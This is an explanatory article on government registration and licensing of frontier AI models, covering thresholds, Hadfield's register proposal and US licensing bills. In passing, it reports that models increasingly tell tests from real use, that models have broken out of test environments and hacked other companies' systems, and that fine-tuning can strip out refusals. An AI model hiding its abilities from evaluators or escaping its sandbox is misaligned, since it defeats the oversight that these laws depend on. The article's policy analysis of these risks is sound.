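# Registering and licensing highly capable AI systems

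## What registration and licensing mean, and how AI models are built and measured

Registration and licensing are two ways a government can oversee the companies that build advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Registration requires a company to give an authority set information about itself or a system, but the company does not need the authority's approval. A license is an authority's permission to do something that is unlawful without it. Governments have long used both, for cars, companies, doctors, vaccines and nuclear reactors.

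Calls to extend registration and licensing to AI multiplied in 2023, after OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT brought the technology to a mass public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed licensing to a US Senate committee that May. In July the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, with Tino Cuéllar and Tim O'Reilly, proposed a national register of large models, a plan Hadfield (2026) restates in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*. The federal government later turned against regulation. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a 2026 comparison of AI laws by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reports that the most demanding US state bills failed and more modest ones became law, although in 2026 the federal government began to intervene in some releases itself.

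Most of the proposals concern general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as writing text, writing code or operating a computer. These proposals mainly target frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability existing at the time.

### The ladder of legal controls

The law has several options between leaving an activity alone and forbidding it. They differ in who must act before the activity is lawful and in what happens if the authority never responds.

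| Control | Who must act before the activity is lawful | If the authority stays silent | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | The developer, by sending a notice | The activity goes ahead | Telling an office about a change of address |
| Registration | The developer, by filing set information | The activity goes ahead once the entry is complete | Registering a car |
| Developer license | The developer applies, then the authority decides | The company may not operate | A doctor's license to practice |
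| Model approval | The developer applies for each model, then the authority decides | That model stays off the market | Approval of a new vaccine |
| Prohibition | Nobody can make it lawful | Nothing changes | The ban on selling cigarettes to children |

One law can contain more than one of these controls. Nova Scotia's *Approval and Notification Procedures Regulations*, part of the Canadian province's environmental law, provide for both approvals, which the province grants after a review, and notifications, which it acknowledges with a receipt.

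Registration demands more than a notice. It creates a lasting entry, which the registrant must usually keep up to date, and failure to register can bring heavy penalties. *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the US Foreign Agents Registration Act. A person who agrees to act for a foreign principal must register within ten days, and a willful violation is punishable by up to five years in prison. Still, this kind of registration does not depend on whether an official thinks the person deserves to be on the list.

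Under a licensing rule, an activity is illegal until officials have examined the applicant and given permission. A developer license would resemble a license to practice medicine, which covers the holder's conduct in general. Model approval would resemble the US procedure for vaccines, which covers a single product. The manufacturer sends its laboratory and clinical studies of the vaccine to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which reviews them and sometimes inspects the factory. The manufacturer cannot sell the vaccine until the agency approves it. A country could require both a developer license and model approval, as many do for drug companies and their drugs.

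Mandatory standards do not fit on the ladder because they govern how a business conducts an activity, while a license determines who may conduct it. McKernon, Glasser and colleagues (2024) note in *AI Model Registries* that authorities might enforce such standards only after a product is on sale, and might never withdraw it.

Legislatures can also make an authority's silence count as approval. In England, West Suffolk Council's *Tacit authorisation* policy lets applicants for certain licenses act as though the council had agreed if they have heard nothing by its target date. Similarly, in Poland, under gov.pl's *Silent Approval Procedure*, applications in selected business matters succeed automatically if the authority neither decides nor objects by the legal deadline.

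The choice of default would matter a good deal for AI. Licensing needs an agency, or at least a dedicated office, with its own criteria and tests. These would take months, if not years, to establish, according to Stanford HAI's policy brief *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*. If the agency fell behind, a rule that treats silence as refusal would hold back every model in the queue, while a rule that treats silence as approval would allow them all to be released unexamined.

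A scheme's official name is a poor guide to what it does. Pesticide makers in the United States must "register" their products, but in substance this is product approval. The Environmental Protection Agency first weighs the costs and benefits of each pesticide's use, and it announces its approval by a "Notice of Registration" under the federal rule in FindLaw's *Notification to applicant*. Hadfield nevertheless lists this among ordinary registration regimes. Medical devices fall between registration and approval. The FDA requires manufacturers to register and list all of them, and also requires approval before sale for some of the riskier ones.

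A register can also work somewhat like a license once a model is on sale. Hadfield proposes requiring commercial buyers to check that a model is registered, and letting the authority suspend a registration if serious risks emerge. Developers could start selling without anyone's approval, but the authority could quickly take a model off the market.

### How developers build and release a model

Today's general-purpose models are neural networks, which are layers of simple processing units joined by connections of different strengths. The strengths are numbers called weights. A training program, not a programmer, sets them by repeatedly showing the model examples, measuring its errors and adjusting the weights to reduce those errors. Anyone with the finished weights and enough computing equipment can run the model and change it.

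The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, divides the process of building an AI model into six stages, which often overlap. In the first, developers collect an immense amount of data, much of it from the internet, remove duplicates and filter out some harmful material.

Pretraining comes next and uses most of the computing hardware. The developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, from which it learns general patterns of language, images or sound. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips. The result is a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet suited to a particular use. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

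Fine-tuning is further training that adapts the model. A developer might train it on a large set of X-ray images, or reward it for answers that people prefer or code that works. Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Fine-tuning needs much less computing power than pretraining, and people other than the original developer can do it. In one method, distillation, a model learns from the outputs of a more powerful one. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

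The developer then builds the model into a product. Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, such as GPT-5, from a system, such as ChatGPT, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and other components. The system often includes the filters that block harmful requests and much of the software that turns a model into an AI agent, which plans and carries out actions with little supervision. Safety tests of the model alone and of the finished product can therefore give different results.

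Many companies release a model by keeping the weights on their own computers and selling access through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets other software send requests to the model. The company can then watch for misuse, correct faults for all users at once and close accounts. Other companies publish the weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight". Such a model isn't necessarily open source, because the developer may withhold the training data and code.

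Open weights let researchers examine the model, small companies adapt it to uses the developer would never have paid for, such as work in a minority language, and users keep sensitive data on their own machines. But the release is irreversible, because copies survive elsewhere even if a website hosting the weights deletes them. A user with some skill can also fine-tune away the model's refusals. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) therefore recommends an assessment designed for open release, rather than one borrowed from closed models, and asks developers to begin it before training. Choices about training data and model size affect the later risk, and the developer cannot revise them once the weights are public.

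Companies release some models late or never. A company can use a new model internally, for instance to write code or assist research, while customers use an older one. Bengio and colleagues report that outsiders know especially little about this internal use. Someone could also steal a model's weights, and would then have the model without any of the company's controls on its use.

### Where a rule could apply

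Existing laws and proposals attach duties at different moments in this process.

- Before training. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a section on "large frontier developer disclosure". As Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* describes the duty, large developers must file a statement with the state's Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. It gives the company's identity and contact details and, if the company is privately or closely held, information about its owners. New York calls this disclosure, but it amounts to registration of the company. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).
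- During development and internal use. Guha and colleagues describe proposals for a license to develop a model, which a company would get only if it had protection against theft and assessed the risks before each large training run.
- Before release. McKernon and colleagues would have developers register a model before they deploy it publicly. A 2023 framework by US Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley went further and would have required a license from an independent oversight body.
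- At the point of sale or use. Hadfield's duty on buyers belongs here. A buyer's software might even check the registration each time it sends the model a request.
- After release. The New York act requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the report must state whether the incident involved internal use, so this duty can apply to a model that is not on the market.

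An authority that steps in before training can assess only the developer's plans. After an open-weight release, it can study the model but cannot recall the copies. Whenever officials examine a model, the version in use a month later may be different because of fine-tuning.

### Compute and evaluation as thresholds

Any such rule needs a threshold, the test that decides which models or developers it covers. Without one, a register would fill with thousands of harmless models. Legislators have used or considered a company's revenue, its number of users, the cost of training and the field in which customers use the model. One group proposed counting a model as advanced if it scored at least 1300 on the SAT, the American college admission test. But most of the debate is about training compute and tested capability.

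Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each roughly one addition or multiplication. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which the Trump administration repealed in January 2025, set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The legal thresholds count operations over the whole training run, but CSIS and Guha and colleagues both describe them as operations per second. The term "FLOPS" causes this confusion because it often refers to that rate, which measures a computer's speed.

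Compute is a candidate measure because more of it has generally produced more capable models. A developer can estimate it in advance from the planned size of the model and the amount of training data, so a rule based on it can apply before the model exists. Officials can also apply such a rule without agreeing on what counts as dangerous. But compute is only a proxy for capability, and Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains have come increasingly from fine-tuning and from letting models compute for longer before they answer.

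A capability evaluation tests what a model can do. The simplest form is a benchmark, a fixed set of scored tasks. Testers may also try to provoke harmful behavior, or ask the model to find and exploit flaws in software. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another attempts it without the model, for example with only an internet search. The difference between the groups' results measures how much the model helps.

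Evaluation is a possible basis for registration or licensing because it can test directly for the dangers that worry legislators. It could identify a small model with a dangerous ability and exempt a large but harmless one. McKernon and colleagues considered good capability tests the ideal basis for a register, but judged those available in 2024 inadequate and used compute, model size and quantity of data instead. Evaluation also requires a model to test, so it can't be used to decide whether training should begin. Bengio and colleagues found it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed.

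### The four positions

Supporters of a register want developers to tell the government what they are building, so that officials can learn enough to decide what further rules, if any, are needed. Supporters of licensing think some models could do such serious harm that nobody should train or release them without official approval. Others would regulate the company, through duties or a developer license covering its conduct as a whole, rather than require permission for each model. Opponents of licensing argue that official approval offers false security and protects large companies from new competitors, as in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank.

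Part of the disagreement is over how great the dangers are. The rest is over narrower questions. Is an AI model enough like a car, a company or a dangerous chemical for the same controls to work? Can regulators use compute or testing to identify the right models, and would that still work as methods change? Have governments that controlled releases done it competently? Would courts allow a license requirement? Could any of these rules cover foreign developers, open weights and models that never leave the company?

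## The case for a register of advanced models

In 2023 governments knew little about the newest AI models beyond what companies chose to publish. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposed that each country start by finding out who was building them. Developers of the most advanced models would have to describe them in confidence to a secure government office, which in the United States might be in the Department of Commerce or the Department of Energy. Offering or using an unregistered model would be illegal. Hadfield was advising OpenAI on policy at the time.

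Proponents of a register argue that a state cannot regulate what it cannot see. Hadfield, restating the proposal in 2026, points out that officials have other ways to learn about most products. They can buy a car and crash-test it, and use public knowledge of physics to help predict the effect of a design change. A leading AI model, by contrast, costs too much for a university to rebuild, its methods are trade secrets, and scientists cannot yet predict how it will behave. Hadfield gives the example of a publicly available model fine-tuned on insecure computer code. It learned to write insecure code, as expected, but it also advised users who were unhappy with a spouse to hire a hitman.

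Experts disagree about the danger of AI, so officials can't simply defer to them. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton think AI threatens humanity's existence, while Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with them, thinks this is ridiculous. Hadfield's argument for a register does not depend on who is right, and the filings would give officials evidence for deciding that.

### Why the line is at the frontier

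The 2023 proposal set the threshold slightly above the capabilities of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. Hadfield explains that the threshold marks the limit of the government's knowledge and doesn't separate dangerous models from harmless ones. Many outsiders have used and tested a model already on sale, but only the developer knows what the next one can do. Hadfield expected the threshold to move as the technology did.

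The line between existing models and more advanced ones is only a rough guide to what officials know. Hadfield and colleagues also wrote in 2023 that only company insiders had full information about the models already in use, so officials were poorly informed about those too. McKernon and colleagues, whose 2024 design for a register Hadfield co-wrote, give a more practical reason for starting just above existing models: it spares developers a lot of retrospective paperwork. They also state the aim differently, as registering all models that might cause significant harm or disruption. On that account the register's target is risk, and being more advanced than existing models is a way to identify which models pose it.

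### What a developer would file

The 2024 design asks only for information that serves a stated government purpose, and mostly for things the developer already knows.

| Subject | What the developer reports | What the form leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Legal name, address, registration or tax number, emergency contact | Revenue and ownership, though a country could add them |
| Size | Total parameters (adjustable values, mainly weights) and the average number active during use | |
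| Training compute | Total FLOP, including fine-tuning, to within 10 percent | |
| Training data | Number of tokens, to within 5 percent, and kinds of data, such as text or genetic sequences | Sources and copyright status |
| Design | Enough for an expert to tell the model from similar ones | Details that would let a rival copy it |
| Hardware | Total computing capacity and any cloud provider | Location of data centers |
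| Security | Measures that protect the weights, data and code | |
| Tests | The nature and results of any evaluations the developer ran | Any compulsory test |
| Use | Main purposes, openness of the weights, monitoring after release | |

A token is a small unit of data, often a word or part of one. Some models use only part of their network on any one input, so the form has fields for both active and total parameters. Hadfield's 2026 version would add a field for where the training data came from.

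The developer must file before it gives the public access, through an API or by publishing the weights. McKernon and colleagues accept that a model can do harm earlier, for example if someone steals the weights or the developer loses control of it in a test. In the long run, they want governments to have information about models during development too. But an early filing would be less reliable because the developer doesn't yet know the model's abilities, and many experimental models are never released to the public.

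Only approved government staff could read an entry. The public could check only whether a particular model is registered. The EU's draft AI Act, by contrast, would have put details of such models in a public database, which Hadfield and colleagues thought gave too little protection to trade secrets.

Developers keep releasing new versions, so McKernon and colleagues propose letting one entry cover a family of models. GPT-3 began as a family of eight models and grew to at least fifty. The FDA makes a similar allowance for a drug sold in several strengths. A new version would need a full filing if it exceeded the largest in its family by, for example, 20 percent in size, training compute or training data, or if it did markedly better on a test of a dangerous ability. For other versions, the developer would send only the name. A model released more than two years after the family's first registration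 would start a new family. The strictest requirement that applied to any member would apply to every member, to discourage a company from putting all its models in one family.

The 20 percent rule would miss most fine-tuning, which can change a model a great deal with little extra compute. In those cases, only a capability evaluation would trigger a full filing, and McKernon and colleagues did not think existing evaluations were reliable.

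Developers would review their entries twice a year. The US Commerce Department proposed quarterly reports in September 2024, but McKernon and colleagues thought these would burden companies without giving officials much more information. Yearly reviews would leave entries out of date for months at a time.

The proposed register includes no licensing requirement or mandatory safety standards. McKernon and colleagues think both work well in mature industries, where regulators understand the risks and know which precautions reduce them. AI safety tests and security standards had not reached that point in 2024, so a government that made them compulsory would have been enforcing rules whose effects nobody understood well.

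### Which models would qualify

McKernon and colleagues give four example criteria, any one of which would be enough to put a model on the register:

- at least 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP of training compute;
- at least 10<sup>14</sup> tokens of training data;
- at least 10<sup>12</sup> active parameters;
- at least 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP, if the developer trained the model mainly on data from a high-risk field, or if someone has shown that it makes the field easier for newcomers to enter.

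The high-risk fields are nuclear and radiological technology, chemical weapons and the effects of chemicals on people, biological sequences and weapons, cybersecurity and cyberattack, and the ability of AI to copy, adapt and improve itself.

They chose these numbers to exclude all models deployed before January 2024 and include the next generation. They cite estimates that the largest training run at the time of publication had used about 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the threshold, and that the largest training set contained 1.6 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens, about a sixth of the token threshold. The two compute figures come from President Biden's 2023 executive order, which used the lower one for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

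The fourth criterion could reach much further than the others. It starts at a thousandth of the general compute threshold and does not exempt general-purpose models, so a fairly small chatbot that proved useful to inexperienced hackers would qualify.

All four numbers would need regular revision. McKernon and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves every eight or nine months. At that rate, after two years a developer could match a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model with a sixth to an eighth of the compute, and would not have to register the new model based on compute.

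### Enforcement through buyers

The main penalty for failing to register would be the loss of customers. In the United States, an employer who knowingly hires someone without permission to work faces penalties, and many employers use a federal system called E-Verify to check. Banks must likewise verify their customers' identities. Hadfield and colleagues would put a similar duty on buyers of AI services. McKernon and colleagues would give each registered model a number that anyone can look up and a digital certificate that is hard to forge. A buyer who used an unregistered model would pay a fine in proportion to the scale of use and, for a large organization, its annual turnover.

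Requiring businesses to buy only registered models spreads the work of enforcement across thousands of companies, which already have contracts and purchasing departments. It also reaches foreign developers, who could not sell to businesses in the country without registering. McKernon and colleagues expect the duty to work best on companies that build AI into phones, search engines and other software, and don't think it worthwhile to prosecute every member of the public who uses an unregistered chatbot. They would give buyers six to twelve months after the register opens to learn the rules.

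Developers would also face fines, usually set as a percentage of annual turnover, because a fixed sum large enough to deter a giant company would ruin a small research team. McKernon and colleagues compare this with the EU's data protection law, which allows fines of up to 4 percent of global turnover.

New York's register of developers, the nearest American equivalent, has much smaller penalties. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that the portal opened in November for companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and that fines are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For the smallest company covered, the first fine would be at most about 0.2 percent of revenue. The act, published by the New York State Senate, also requires the registered companies to share the cost of running the scheme.

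### One model from filing to suspension

Suppose a company has trained a model with 3 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP on 4 × 10<sup>13</sup> tokens. The model is below the data threshold but above the compute threshold, so the company must register it. The company files the form, receives a number and a certificate, and starts selling access. It doesn't need anyone's approval and could file and launch on the same day.

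A bank wants the model for its customer service. It looks up the model's number in the register, finds a valid entry and signs a contract. Two months later the developer releases a version with 10 percent more training compute and sends the register only the name. At the half-yearly review, the developer confirms that the entry is still accurate. The next version uses 30 percent more training compute than the one before it, so the developer has to file in full.

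Then a rival developer reports that its own model, built in much the same way, can guide an amateur through making a dangerous pathogen. The first company has never tested for this. Officials compare the two entries, decide the risk is serious and suspend the first company's registration. The public lookup now shows the model as suspended, and the bank must stop using it or face a fine. This is what Hadfield means by calling registration an off switch. The model's customers are legally bound to stop using it, so officials don't have to enter a data center or take control of a computer.

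How quickly this happened would depend on how often buyers checked the register. If the bank checked only before signing the contract, it might go on using the model for months. An automatic check at every request, which Hadfield suggests, would prevent this, but developers and the register's operators would first have to build the systems for it. Hadfield leaves open whether the duty should apply to a business that downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines.

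### Would officials act on what they learned?

A register might fill up with filings that nobody checks. Guha and colleagues point to the US database in which sponsors of clinical trials must record their results. In one sample, almost 55 percent of trials violated the reporting rules. Officials can penalize sponsors thousands of dollars a day for late reports, but they had avoided punishing anyone. AI filings could be even harder to verify, because some claims about a model require an in-depth audit and the regulator may have no power to inspect.

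Buyer checks would solve part of this problem. A company that never registered would lose business customers without any official taking it to court. But a buyer can see only that an entry exists. If the entry is false or out of date, somebody in government must notice and be willing to suspend it, and the clinical trials system lacked that willingness. The office would also need skilled staff, and Stanford HAI reports that fewer than 1 percent of new AI PhDs choose government jobs. Hadfield hopes the register would build expertise inside government, but the office would need some of that expertise from the beginning.

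Guha and colleagues also worry about the number of models, since Hugging Face, a site where developers share them, held more than 120,000 at the time. This is less of a problem for the 2024 design, whose criteria would have excluded practically all of them. Evasion is a more serious problem. When the United States restricted exports of powerful chips to China, the chipmaker Nvidia designed slower ones that fell below the limit. An AI developer could similarly train several models just under the threshold and combine their outputs.

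Even an accurate filing might be of little use if officials had no power to act on it. Hadfield and colleagues reply that existing laws already cover some of the worst uses, such as biological weapons and forbidden exports, and that the filings would help officials enforce them. The legislature would need time to pass new laws for dangers that existing ones don't cover. Suspension is the only quick remedy in the scheme, and it cannot recall weights people have already downloaded.

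Stanford HAI, despite its doubts, supports "lightweight registration" alongside a system for reporting harmful incidents. When one model fails, officials could use the register to find others that might fail in the same way, which would be useful even if they had no power to suspend models.

### Would the register attract thieves?

The register would collect several companies' secrets in one place, and governments have lost sensitive information before. McKernon and colleagues cite the 2015 breach at the US Office of Personnel Management, which affected 22.1 million records. They propose leaving the most sensitive material with the companies, so the form excludes the weights and training data themselves, the location of data centers, and the precise design of the model.

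Yet they also suggest that developers summarize their attempts to break the model's safeguards, including the successful ones, and provide case-by-case test results where possible. They warn elsewhere in the report that such results could help criminals misuse a model. Someone who stole the register could learn the weak points of several leading models at once. Leaving out the case-by-case results would make the register less useful to a thief, but officials would find it harder to check what developers told them.

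### Is it a first step toward licensing?

Opponents of regulation suspect that a register is a step towards stricter controls, and its supporters have given them some grounds. Hadfield and colleagues called registration "an important foundational step" where policymakers want licensing. McKernon and colleagues deny that the register is a way to introduce excessive regulation, but they say it would make licensing, government audits and compulsory off switches possible. Convergence Analysis, the research group that published their design, predicted in a separate 2024 review that registers would help governments require safety assessments before release and potentially disable risky models.

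Supporters answer that each of these steps would need its own decision, and that good information could also persuade legislators to leave AI alone. This answer is fair for the filings, but less so for the off switch. In 2023 the proposal mentioned removal from the register as a penalty for inadequate or deceptive disclosure. By 2026 Hadfield also wanted officials to be able to suspend a model because it was dangerous. McKernon and colleagues distinguish licensing from mandatory standards on the grounds that a license takes effect before release and comes with a way to remove the product from the market. A register with an off switch has the second feature. Someone who opposes licensing could still support a register that allows suspension only for false or missing information, but officials would then have no quick way to halt sales of a dangerous model whose developer had reported it honestly.

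## The case for requiring a license

A register that lets officials halt sales of a dangerous model takes effect only after the developer has released it. Supporters of licensing think this is too late to prevent the worst harms. They would require the developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it or, in some proposals, before training it.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Suppose a developer publishes the weights of a model that turns out to help amateurs spread a deadly disease. A legal order could not retrieve the copies, and payment could not undo the deaths. The same is true if a thief steals the weights.

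"Frontier AI Regulation," a July 2023 paper by Markus Anderljung and more than twenty colleagues, including Gillian Hadfield, explained why highly capable AI models are hard to control after release. Dangerous abilities can appear without the developer expecting them. Developers have no reliable way to stop people from misusing a model in wide use, and its abilities soon spread through open release, theft or imitation. The paper called for safety standards, registration and ways to make companies comply, and offered licensing as one of those ways. Sam Altman had been more definite in his Senate testimony that May, when he called for a new agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capability and could take the license away.

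The usual alternative to licensing is liability, under which victims sue the developer after the harm. Liability gives a company a reason to be careful, but the company can't lose more than it is worth. Suppose a release has one chance in 1,000 of causing $10 trillion in damage, which is an expected damage of $10 billion. A company worth $500 billion would have an expected loss of at most $500 million, a twentieth of the expected damage. The victims would also have to prove that the model contributed to the harm. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, traces much of the support for licensing to this worry about rules that apply only after the harm has occurred.

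A license also requires the developer, who holds most of the relevant information, to show that a model is safe enough to release, and it keeps the model off the market if that is in doubt. Without a license requirement, officials who want to stop a release must show that the model is dangerous. Third Way's *Check Before Launch* argues that the United States already vets cars, medicines and nuclear technology before they reach the public. Medicines and reactors do need approval, but cars are a poor example because American manufacturers certify their own.

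Companies have promised to stop voluntarily if their models become too dangerous. The office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, who has sponsored a bill to ban superintelligence, lists such pledges by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic and complains that none has taken meaningful steps to back them up. A company that pauses alone may lose customers to a rival that continues. A license requirement would hold all companies in a country to the same rule, including any that never made a pledge.

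The argument is strongest for open weights, which a developer can't withdraw after release. A company that sells access through an API can withdraw a faulty model within hours, which is soon enough for many harms, but not if a user has already obtained instructions for a weapon. How strongly this supports licensing depends on how likely such a case is, and supporters and opponents often disagree about that.

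### From application to appeal

Proposals differ in their details, but a full licensing process would have roughly seven steps. Several examples below come from the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S. 5616), which Mitt Romney and four other U.S. senators introduced that December.

1. The company applies. It describes the model and its intended uses, and explains how it would shut the model down if something went wrong.
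2. The company submits safety evidence. Under S. 5616 it would run a test that the government had designed and send in the results.
3. Outsiders check the evidence. They might be government staff or private testers, and they might test the model themselves or only review the company's results. S. 5616 provides for a review of the results, and officials could demand more material.
4. The authority grants or refuses the license, usually with conditions. Smith suggests secure hardware, limits on which employees can reach the weights, and repeated tests during training.
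5. The company monitors the model in use. Smith thinks it likely that many models will show new abilities or weaknesses after release, and would have developers watch inputs and outputs for danger.
6. The authority can suspend the license. The company must then cut off access or, if it has published the weights, stop distributing them.
7. The company can appeal. S. 5616 would entitle it to an explanation, a second review and then an appeal to the Secretary of Commerce.

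The last step raises the question of who should make the final technical judgment. A reader commenting on *RTFB on the New Proposed CAIP AI Bill*, an essay about the Center for AI Policy's licensing bill, would rather have experts decide whether a model qualifies and judges check only that the process was fair. S. 5616 keeps the appeal within the department that made the first decision.

### Training, internal use or release

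Smith divides frontier development into acquiring hardware, training and deployment, and shows how a license could apply at each stage. Microsoft would need a license for the data centers where OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI would need another to train a model there and a third to offer it to customers. A government could instead issue a single license before development begins, with conditions on every stage that follows.

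A license to train a model can require the developer to protect it against theft. Smith gives the example of a competing country stealing an unreleased model from a data center with poor security. But officials deciding whether to grant the license would have only the developer's plans to judge.

After training, a company may use the model internally for months. Officials could test the finished model during that time, and would have some reason to. Rep. Sara Jacobs says in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from her office, that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". A license for internal use could be the most disruptive of the three to daily work, because developers try out many experimental versions. Lawmakers would have to specify how much use, and by how many employees,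 requires permission.

Requiring a license to release a model interferes least with research and lets officials see the most evidence. It does nothing about a model that has already escaped or been stolen. S. 5616 defines deployment as giving access to a model outside the developer's custody, so a company could keep using a model internally after the government blocked its release.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, from ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, proposes requiring licenses at several points. Models above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in S. 5616, would need a training license. Data centers and cloud providers with a capacity above 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second would need a compute license, which would oblige them to track their hardware and check who their customers are. Companies that build products on a licensed model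 would need an application license stating the purpose and the sector. An independent, bipartisan commission would run the system, and fees from the companies could pay for it. The training and application licenses seem to apply to particular models and products, which makes them closer to model approval, although ControlAI calls this licensing developers.

The compute license would apply to fairly small facilities. A data center at the threshold of 10<sup>17</sup> operations per second would need more than three years at full speed to reach 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The low threshold could catch a developer who divides one training run among many small sites, but it would also require licenses for many sites that could never train a frontier model alone. The threshold for data centers in S. 5616 is a thousand times higher, and owners would have to report only the location and the owner's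 name.

ControlAI would also ban AI systems that can surpass human intelligence in general tasks, break out of their designated environment, or improve other AI systems. The ban would apply even to models too small to need a license.

### The bills in Congress

The framework that Senators Blumenthal and Hawley published in September 2023 came closer to a developer license. According to Blumenthal's office, companies making sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for high-risk uses, such as facial recognition, would register with an independent oversight body. A license would require programs for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting, and the body could audit the companies.

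Later bills focus on the release of individual models. S. 5616 was the earliest of the four in the table. Sanders and Rep. Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, now H.R. 10538, in September 2026 (Roll Call, *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders*, 2026). Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3, according to Targeted News Service. Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have circulated a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the MONITOR and SAFE texts with a third bill, the FRONTIER Act.

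| Bill | Who decides | What it covers | Evidence | Control over release | Status on December 5, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S. 5616 | An under secretary of commerce | Models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations that are general-purpose or made for certain dangerous fields | The developer's results on a government test | Government may block | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| H.R. 10538 | The secretary of a new Department of Artificial Intelligence | "Advanced" AI, as the secretary defines it | Plans before development; access to the company's facilities | Approval required; superintelligence banned | Introduced in the House |
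| MONITOR | A new regulator in the Commerce Department | Advanced models | Checks by independent verification organizations | Approval required | Introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE | The Secretary of Commerce | Frontier models, in internal use and on release | Tests by government evaluators inside the company | Government may block | Discussion draft |

H.R. 10538 and MONITOR are true licensing bills because a developer could not release a covered model without approval. Hashim and colleagues think MONITOR would in effect write the Trump administration's current practice into law. The Center for American Progress, a think tank critical of the administration, likewise calls that practice a de facto licensing regime.

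S. 5616 stops short of licensing because a developer could lawfully release a model if officials did nothing. The developer must test the model, notify the government and submit the results, but the under secretary "may" review the model and does not have to. The bill forbids a company to deploy a model only if the under secretary has already prohibited it. Nothing in the text makes the developer wait for the review, though the Secretary of Commerce could set timelines by regulation.

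SAFE combines mandatory safety standards with a power to block. Hashim and colleagues judge it stronger than MONITOR, which shows that legal form is a poor guide to strictness. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to maintain a set level of human oversight. In effect, it could forbid fully automated AI research, which a license covering only releases would not restrict.

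The bills also differ greatly in how freely officials could change the threshold. Under S. 5616, the Secretary of Commerce would recommend changes at least every two years, based on what models can do, but Congress would have to enact them. Under H.R. 10538, the secretary could redefine "advanced" AI as the technology develops, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*. A definition the secretary can change would go out of date less easily, but a developer planning a long training run would find it harder to know whether the model would need permission.

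Some of the definitions in H.R. 10538 are very broad. Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people, but Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also includes systems that only match human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban AI with "precursor" traits, among them the capacity to deceive people or to modify its own functions. Read literally, a ban on any capacity to deceive could cover models that companies already sell, so the ban's scope would depend heavily on the department's rules.

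Penalties under S. 5616 include up to ten years in prison for knowingly deploying a prohibited model and fines of up to $1 million a day for failing to comply with any part of the act. Wilkins reports 20-year prison sentences for the worst offenders under H.R. 10538, and ten-year industry bans for individual employees. Jacobs promises civil penalties under SAFE, which would also make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. SAFE would therefore combine official control before release with lawsuits afterwards.

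A new agency takes time to set up, and the bills differ on what companies may do in the meantime. H.R. 10538 would pause advanced AI development until the regulator had rules and a review process. S. 5616 gave the government 180 days to create its office and a year to write the test and the regulations, with no pause. SAFE would give the Secretary of Commerce emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start after 18 months, a delay that Hashim and colleagues consider the bill's biggest problem.

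None of these proposals is close to becoming law. H.R. 10538 and MONITOR will lapse when the present Congress ends on January 3, 2027, unless it passes them first. Their sponsors could reintroduce them in the next Congress, which Democrats will control. Only SAFE has a Republican sponsor, Maloy, and Wilkins leaves open whether more moderate Democrats will support H.R. 10538.

### Is there a standard to license against?

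An applicant for a license needs to know what would count as safe enough, but there is no agreed standard for frontier models. Smith, who thinks licensing deserves serious consideration, wrote in 2024 that the science of AI evaluation was "very much in its infancy".

Officials can check some license conditions without that science, such as whether a company guards its weights, reports incidents and watches for misuse. Most of the Blumenthal–Hawley conditions are of this kind. Meeting them would show that a company was careful, but a careful company can still build a dangerous model.

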